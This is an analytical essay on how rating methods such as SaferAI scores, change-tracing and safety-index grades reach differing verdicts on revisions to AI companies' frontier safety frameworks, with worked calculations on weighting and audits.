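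Every coder in the table is a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. No human coded independently of Zhu, who also wrote the rules, settled the disputes and had a hypothesis to test. On announcements, the models agreed with one another more than with him. Similar training may lead the models to read the text in the same way, or Zhu's judgments may be unusual, and only independent human coders could show which. Zhu has published the instructions and the sample so that others can code it themselves. Anthropic is also one of the companies under study, but there is little sign that the coders favoured it, since version 3.0 of its framework has one of the highest shares of weakenings.

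### Scoring by consensus

SaferAI's researchers instead reviewed and revised the scores until disagreements were minimal. This should catch careless mistakes, but the final scores don't show how much the researchers disagreed at first. Stelling and colleagues give no agreement statistic in describing the process. They accept that reasonable evaluators could differ over whether a passage addresses a criterion "partially" (25%) or "moderately" (50%).

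The effect of such differences on a total depends on whether they point the same way. Suppose a second team differed from SaferAI by one 25-point step on 13 of the 65 criteria, and that all criteria counted equally. If the second team was stricter every time, the total would fall by

13 × 25 / 65 = 5 points

If each difference was equally likely to go up or down, most would cancel out, and the typical change in the total would be

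√13 × 25 / 65 ≈ 1.4 points

A new scorer who is consistently stricter could therefore make an unchanged framework look noticeably weaker.

SaferAI also gives different governance scores in different parts of its paper. G42 has 38% in the results table and 42% in the discussion, OpenAI 35% and 39%, and xAI 16% and 19%. The figure in the discussion is higher wherever the two differ, so Stelling and colleagues may have written the discussion using an earlier round of scores.

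Governance makes up a quarter of the total, so a four-point difference there moves the total by one point. That is enough to matter at the top of the ranking. With the higher governance score, OpenAI's total would be

(32 + 28 + 38 + 39) / 4 = 34.25

Anthropic's four scores also average 34.25, so the two companies would tie for first place. If a revision moved a governance score by four points or a total by one, the change would be no larger than the inconsistencies already in the paper.

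### Why rating bodies disagree

Different organisations can disagree much more than that. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but Meta only 5%.

Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social performance. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), divided the disagreement between such ratings into three parts:

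- **Scope:** the raters consider different things.
- **Measurement:** they consider the same thing but judge it differently.
- **Weighting:** they give the same thing different importance.

Weighting can explain why SaferAI puts Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind scores seven points higher on risk treatment, and Meta scores higher on the other three dimensions. If risk treatment counted for slightly more than a third of the total instead of a quarter, and the other three shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would come out ahead.

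But no weighting of SaferAI's four dimension scores could reproduce AI Lab Watch's result. Meta's lowest dimension score is 15%, so its total couldn't fall to the 5% that AI Lab Watch gives it. Google DeepMind's lead couldn't exceed seven points, but AI Lab Watch puts it 15 points ahead.

Stelling and colleagues explain the gap by scope, because other assessments also consider safety research and model cards. That is a plausible explanation, but it has a limit. Suppose AI Lab Watch also thought Meta's framework deserved 21%, on the same scale. Even if Meta got nothing for everything else, its total could be as low as 5% only if the framework counted for less than a quarter:

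5 / 21 ≈ 0.24

If AI Lab Watch gave frameworks more weight than that, it must also have judged Meta's framework more harshly, which is a difference in measurement. The matching 20% scores for Google DeepMind don't show agreement either, because different judgments can average to the same score.

The same division helps when people disagree about a revision. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in version 3.0, while SaferAI found them less precise. Both were describing the same sentences, so a reader can settle this disagreement about measurement by comparing the two versions. But when one rater looks only at the framework and another also considers the company's research, both can be right.

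### When practice departs from the text

Raters who all agree about a framework can still be wrong about what the company does. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A rater scoring the framework would have given xAI credit for a commitment it wasn't keeping.

Stelling and colleagues add, citing AI Lab Watch, that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version in August. It isn't clear that xAI broke a rule by releasing the model, because xAI expected the draft to apply only to models it hadn't yet begun to develop. But comparing the two texts would show only that some thresholds were gone, not that a released model had already exceeded them.

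Conduct can also get worse while the text stays the same, and comparing published documents would not reveal it. OpenAI has not replaced its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. Yet according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of them breached Hugging Face. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing, and it reported that the appropriate security checks did not take place.

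A company's practice can also be stronger than its framework. OpenAI let outside assessors work on site in November 2026, after loosening its promise of external access, and Anthropic paused releases that month though no rule required it to. California's fines also give companies a reason to delete promises they still intend to keep. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal exposure is the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide.

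Companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises when they are unlikely to have to act on them. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. The leading developers might learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that less advanced developers face less pressure to carry out what they write.

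How much outsiders can check depends on the commitment:

| Commitment | Evidence that the company kept it | Who can normally see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish evaluation results | A model card or report | Anyone |
| Keep a model below a limit on a public test | A repeat of the test | Anyone with suitable access to the model |
| Restrict access to model weights | Access records | The company and its auditors |
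| Pause training until security is ready | Records of how the company used its computing power | The company and its auditors |
| Protect staff who report violations | Interviews and case records | The company and its auditors |

When a developer weakens one of the first two commitments, outsiders can still see whether its behaviour changes. For the other three, they may have only the wording to judge by.

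### What outside audits could add

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors access to the confidential evidence. Auditors would interview staff and examine models, training processes, governance records and the use of computing power. They would compare the company's conduct with its own policies, regulation and industry best practice. If a company had loosened its policies, auditors would still judge it against the other two standards.

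The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. For now, an audit can make it harder for a company to misrepresent its practice, but a clean result doesn't rule out misrepresentation.

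Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks when a model or the software around it changes, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Policy revisions create the same problem. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an annual review would have to state which version it used for each finding.

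Existing promises of outside review are much narrower than this proposal. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether the company had followed its procedures. An auditor could confirm that the company had written a required report without judging whether the report's conclusion was right. None of the twelve developers commits to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

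Auditors may also hesitate to criticise the companies that pay them. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and looking for other ways to pay for audits. Some of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI developers, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in auditing's growth as well as experience of its problems.

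Outside auditing may soon become more common. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. The agreement calls for independent audits, stronger internal controls and review by a committee of each company's board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the agreement as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

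According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post), the companies agreed that each will hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027. On Zhu's ladder, hiring an auditor is a firm commitment, while the board review is only an intention.

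A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The announced deadlines also don't mention safety frameworks or require the auditors to publish anything. Only six of the twelve developers with frameworks signed the accord.

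Zhu's data list 56 commitments that Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated in version 3.0. If the auditors do examine frameworks and have access to the company's records, they could check whether Anthropic was keeping each commitment before the change and whether it still does what it had promised.

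## Revisions that give up specificity for breadth

Two raters can agree on every change in a revision and still disagree about whether the framework got stronger, because they have to weigh gains against losses of a different kind. This comparison is hardest when a developer broadens the framework's scope but is less specific about what it will do within that scope.

Naver, for example, previously aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Zhu records that in July 2026 the company replaced this schedule with assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards. Naver said it would replace a single criterion based on performance with separate criteria for context, use case and impact. With the new criteria, it could catch a model that is no more capable than the last one but has a more dangerous use, but it gave up a schedule that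 let outsiders know when to expect a test.

Anthropic also gave up specificity for breadth in version 3.0 of its framework. It had previously promised a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods, or six months of other improvements. Version 3.0 replaced that trigger with regular Risk Reports. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds across twelve revisions, and observes that revisions repeatedly removed numbers from these commitments.

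### How an average hides the trade

Suppose a hypothetical framework scores 30% on each of SaferAI's four dimensions. The developer adds a new area of risk, which raises its score for risk identification by ten points. It also makes a threshold vaguer, which lowers its score for risk analysis by ten points. The total stays the same:

before: (30 + 30 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 30

after: (40 + 20 + 30 + 30) / 4 = 30

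The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre call this property compensability in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices from many measurements. They point out that the weights in such an average determine how large a gain in one measurement makes up for a loss in another, whatever the designer meant the weights to represent.

SaferAI's exchange rates favour breadth. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver's old framework 90% for how often it tests, one of the highest marks on that criterion, which has this weight in the total:

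0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Losing the whole mark for its schedule would lower Naver's total by only 1.1 points. Raising its mark for covering known risks from 25% to 50% would add 1.25 points, so Naver could drop the schedule, cover another risk or two, and get a higher score.

The handbook discusses the geometric mean as a partial remedy. With four scores, this means multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives low scores more influence than an ordinary average does. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, but their geometric means are about 2.1 and 6.

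However, a geometric mean would not reliably reveal a loss of detail. The table shows the same ten-point trade in three hypothetical frameworks, each scoring 30% on the other two dimensions.

| Identification | Analysis | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 → 40 | 30 → 20 | 30 → 30 | 30 → 29.1 |
| 20 → 30 | 30 → 20 | 27.5 → 27.5 | 27.1 → 27.1 |
| 10 → 20 | 30 → 20 | 25 → 25 | 22.8 → 24.5 |

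The geometric mean rewards balance between dimensions, so a developer that starts with narrow coverage can improve its score by broadening that coverage, even if it gives up precise thresholds to do so.

Switching to a geometric mean would also change SaferAI's ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34.25 to 33.25 on the ordinary average of their dimension scores, but OpenAI would lead by 33.0 to 32.4 on the geometric mean because its scores are more even. A geometric mean of the individual criteria would be useless because every framework would score zero. A single zero makes the product zero, and every developer has a zero for letting outside evaluators report without interference.

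### What counts as a gain in tracing

Tracing records each loss separately, but anyone who sums up the results has to decide how to count new commitments. Zhu's finding that 75% of changes weakened a commitment excludes the 173 additions he also counted. If every addition counts as a gain, the share of changes that are weakenings falls to 48% (230 of 480).

The next table repeats this calculation for each revision, using Zhu's counts. The last column shows how much an average addition would have to be worth, compared with a weakening, for gains to equal losses. With W weakenings, S strengthenings and A additions, this break-even value is

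v = (W − S) / A

For Google DeepMind's version 3.0, that is (17 − 7) / 8 = 1.25. The table omits xAI's revision of its draft in February 2025, which changed one commitment.

| Revision | Weakening share without additions | Weakening share with additions as gains | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 → 2.0 | 82% | 47 of 79 (59%) | 1.7 |
| Anthropic 2.2 → 3.0 | 93% | 56 of 86 (65%) | 2.0 |
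| OpenAI Beta → 2 | 94% | 30 of 42 (71%) | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 → 3.0 | 74% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 1.25 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 → 3.1 | 38% | 6 of 27 (22%) | Gains lead anyway |
| Meta 1.1 → 2 | 46% | 11 of 81 (14%) | Gains lead anyway |
| Microsoft 2025 → 2026 | 69% | 9 of 21 (43%) | 0.6 |
| Naver 2024 → 2.0 | 73% | 11 of 24 (46%) | 0.8 |
| xAI February → August 2025 | 63% | 17 of 34 (50%) | 1.0 |
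| xAI August → December 2025 | 25% | 1 of 9 (11%) | Gains lead anyway |
| xAI December 2025 → June 2026 | 71% | 24 of 44 (55%) | 1.4 |

Zhu gives two counts, 23 and 24, of the changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's version 3.0. The 74% is based on 23 and the other figures are based on 24, but the same side has the majority with either count.

Counting additions as gains reverses the majority for Microsoft and Naver and produces a tie for xAI's August 2025 framework. The Naver result is doubtful because Zhu compared the new framework with an English summary of the old one, so some of the "additions" may have been in the original.

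The overall drop to 48% is also fragile, because Meta's revision accounts for 57 of the 173 additions. Without that revision, the share of weakenings would be 55%. Even with it, gains would equal losses only if at least 153 of the 173 additions were real gains, each worth as much as a weakening.

A large number of additions may not mean much, because a new sentence about what a company might consider counts the same as a new duty. A new sentence can also be a loophole. Zhu writes that version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no clause on competitors' models, and he codes the new clause as a weakening. Someone who counted every new provision as a gain would count that clause in the company's favour.

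Leaving out additions can be just as misleading. If a developer added a full set of rules for a new risk and loosened one old sentence, a count of changes to existing commitments would show only a weakening.

Some additions also appear outside the safety framework. Six days after Anthropic released version 3.0, its separate compliance framework introduced what the company called "nascent" risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The 26 additions Zhu counts for version 3.0 come from the policy itself, so they don't include this added breadth.

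Mixed changes raise the same problem inside a single commitment. Under Zhu's rule, one loss is enough to make a commitment weakened, no matter what it gained. The opposite rule, under which one gain makes it strengthened, would be equally consistent. Combining the choices about mixed changes and additions gives six possible answers, all based on the same coding:

| Mixed changes | Weakening share without additions | Weakening share with additions as gains |
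|---|---|---|
| Count as weakened (Zhu's rule) | 230 of 306 (75%) | 230 of 480 (48%) |
| Excluded | 177 of 252 (70%) | 177 of 426 (42%) |
| Count as strengthened | 177 of 306 (58%) | 177 of 480 (37%) |

In Zhu's sample of 50 commitments, using a different coder changed the share of weakenings by seven or eight percentage points, while counting the same codes differently can change it by 38. The rule for counting mixed changes matters less than whether additions are included, since weakenings remain the majority under all three versions of that rule as long as additions are excluded.

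### One revision, several verdicts

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is a good test case because outsiders have applied most of the methods to it. The company added reviews of some internal deployments and a threshold for harmful manipulation, but loosened much of the existing text.

| Method | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's nine elements | All nine present before and after | No change |
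| Grid of risks and provisions | Two gains, one small loss, one unclear | Broader |
| SaferAI's total | 20% before and after | No change |
| SaferAI's reading of the changed passages | Five changes, all lowering marks | Weaker |
| AI Safety Index grade for frameworks | D+ before, C+ after | Stronger |
| Number of commitments | 33 before, 39 after | More commitments |
| Tracing without additions | 17 weakened, 7 strengthened | Weaker |
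| Tracing with additions as gains | 17 losses, 15 gains | Slightly weaker |
| Comparison of thresholds | Less precise, some earlier and some later | Mixed |
| Announcement and press reports | A new risk and wider reviews | Stronger |

The announcement and the grid both make the revision look stronger because they highlight new topics. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025), Google DeepMind released the new version to strengthen oversight of powerful systems. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* describes new protections and wider oversight of internal deployments. These descriptions are accurate, but Google DeepMind had not clearly announced any of the 17 weakenings, so reporters would have had to compare the two versions to find them.

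SaferAI's total probably stayed the same because changes in some criteria offset changes in others. The two scoring rounds were similar, since Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that the July 2025 round also used 65 criteria. The five changes SaferAI lists affected only four criteria: monitoring of safeguards, capability thresholds, risk tolerance, and advice to management. The other 61 could have stayed the same or risen.

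SaferAI may also have missed some consequences of the revision. In their company summaries, Stelling and colleagues still praise Google DeepMind for having three named councils involved in risk decisions, although they list the removal of those names among the changes in version 3.0. The unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that the gains and losses were equal.

The Future of Life Institute's grades differ most from the tracing. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), published before the revision, gave Google DeepMind's framework a D+. The December edition gave it a C+, a full letter higher. But Anthropic and OpenAI also rose, from C to C+, without replacing their frameworks between the two editions, so about 0.3 of Google DeepMind's gain of one grade point could have come from a more generous panel or from other evidence. The panel didn't raise every company's grade, since Meta's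 stayed at D+.

Both results reversed after version 3.1. Zhu's tracing shows more strengthenings than weakenings, but the company's grade fell to a C in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The reviewers may have been reacting to earlier weakenings, which they criticise in that edition, rather than to the new text. A panel can notice a loss one edition late, whereas tracing links it to the revision in which it happened.

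Tracing is also sensitive to coding decisions here. If additions count as gains, recoding just two weakenings as strengthenings would give gains the majority. Both counts also weight every change equally, though one of the eight additions might matter more than several of the losses.

Most of these results are compatible. The real disagreement is over how much the wider coverage matters compared with the lost detail.

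The company's previous revision was similar. It added deceptive alignment as a risk, but Stelling and colleagues note that it also removed a target date for implementing the framework and replaced a set schedule of evaluations with "regular" ones. If each new risk makes up for a loss of detail, a framework's score can stay level for years while its older commitments become steadily harder to check.

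### Ways to judge a mixed revision

The simplest remedy is to publish a profile instead of a total. A profile of version 3.0 would report coverage, thresholds, approval before release and monitoring afterwards on separate lines. A gain on one line wouldn't offset a loss on another, and a reader who cares mostly about one line could find it. But many readers want to know whether the revision was an improvement overall, and they can't get that from a profile. The company can also quote the favourable lines and leave out the rest.

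A stricter rule is to call a version stronger only if nothing important got weaker. Developers then can't offset a loss with an unrelated gain. But if every commitment counts as important, the rule almost never gives an answer. All twelve revisions in Zhu's main data weakened at least one commitment, so none would count as stronger. Eleven also contained gains, so only xAI's draft, which made a single change, was clearly weaker.

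To be useful, the rule needs a short list of important commitments, and raters should write that list before they see the new text. Otherwise they can choose commitments that give the verdict they already prefer. Even with a good list, the rule makes it harder for a developer to correct a mistake, because replacing a badly designed commitment with a looser but more workable one would rule out a favourable verdict.

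Raters could instead keep a total score but rule that gains elsewhere can't make up for a few losses. If a company dropped its promise to halt development when safeguards aren't ready, for example, no number of new risk categories could make the revision stronger overall. This would fix a serious problem with SaferAI's total, where losing that promise lowers the score by at most 3.25 points. But developers would learn which commitments are protected and could loosen the others. Raters would also have to decide how much loosening counts as a loss, or softening one word could count the same as deleting the promise.

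Weighting changes by the severity of the risk comes closer to what most people care about. Suppose a precise rule gives a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous model before release, a vague rule gives 40%, and no rule gives 0%. Adding a vague rule for a new risk gains 40 percentage points, while making one existing precise rule vague loses 20. The trade is worthwhile unless the old risk is more than twice as severe as the new one. If the developer instead makes three precise rules vague when it adds the new one, and all four risks are equally severe, it loses 60 points and gains 40.

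Nobody has reliable figures to put into such a calculation, and the available definitions of severe harm differ widely. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No developer states how much risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability. Severity weights would therefore mostly reflect the rater's own beliefs, especially about loss of control, where experts disagree a great deal.

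Publishing results under several weightings shows that dependence. The OECD and the Joint Research Centre recommend testing how much an index changes under different assumptions, and the break-even values above are a simple version of that test. On the plain counts, Meta's second version and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 come out ahead however little an addition is worth. OpenAI's version 2 comes out ahead only if an average addition is worth almost three weakenings. The break-even value for Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is 1.25, so a confident verdict either way would need further argument.

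Using several weightings may produce results that support either verdict, and people will quote the one they like. Someone also has to choose the range of weights. Including absurd weights makes every verdict look uncertain, while a narrow range can make a disputed verdict look solid.

These remedies work better together. A rater could publish a profile, check a short list of commitments fixed in advance, and give an overall verdict only if it holds across a reasonable range of weights. Some revisions would then get no verdict, but that seems better than a total whose direction depends on an unexplained choice about how to count additions.

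### When breadth is worth the loss

The best argument for breadth is that introducing a rule for a new risk probably does more than adding detail to an existing rule. Before version 3.0, Google DeepMind's framework gave the company no reason to test for harmful manipulation and no grounds for holding back a model that was good at it. Even a vague threshold requires someone to build tests and make a decision. The company developed new evaluations for manipulation, so adding the threshold in version 3.0 seems to have had some practical effect.

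The lost detail may also have been less useful than it looked. A specific threshold can measure the wrong thing, or be less precise than it seems, as the old "2x" figure was. More general wording can also be easier to extend to new risks. Version 3.0 defines several misuse thresholds by the severe harm a model would add, and the same approach works for manipulation, which has no equivalent of a laboratory protocol to test against.

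Developers can also add a risk first and work out the details later. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added its lower tier of thresholds and gave governance its own chapter. Zhu's counts for versions 3.0 and 3.1 total 23 weakenings, 17 strengthenings and 19 additions, a much better balance than version 3.0 had alone. These totals may count some commitments twice, once when the company loosened them and again when it tightened them, so comparing versions 2.0 and 3.1 directly would be fairer.

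But this argument only justifies losses that were needed to gain the breadth. Google DeepMind could have added manipulation while keeping its promise to update its safety cases, the names of its councils, and the list of evidence for reviewing safeguards. On these points, version 3.0 should be compared with the old wording plus the new risk, and it is weaker than that.

Other revisions suggest that companies can add a lot without giving up much. Meta added 57 commitments and weakened 11, and Google DeepMind's version 3.1 added 11 and weakened 6. A developer that says it had to be less specific to cover more should be able to explain why it couldn't keep the old wording of each commitment it loosened. Limited staff time could be a good reason to test less often, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop naming the body that approves its safety cases.
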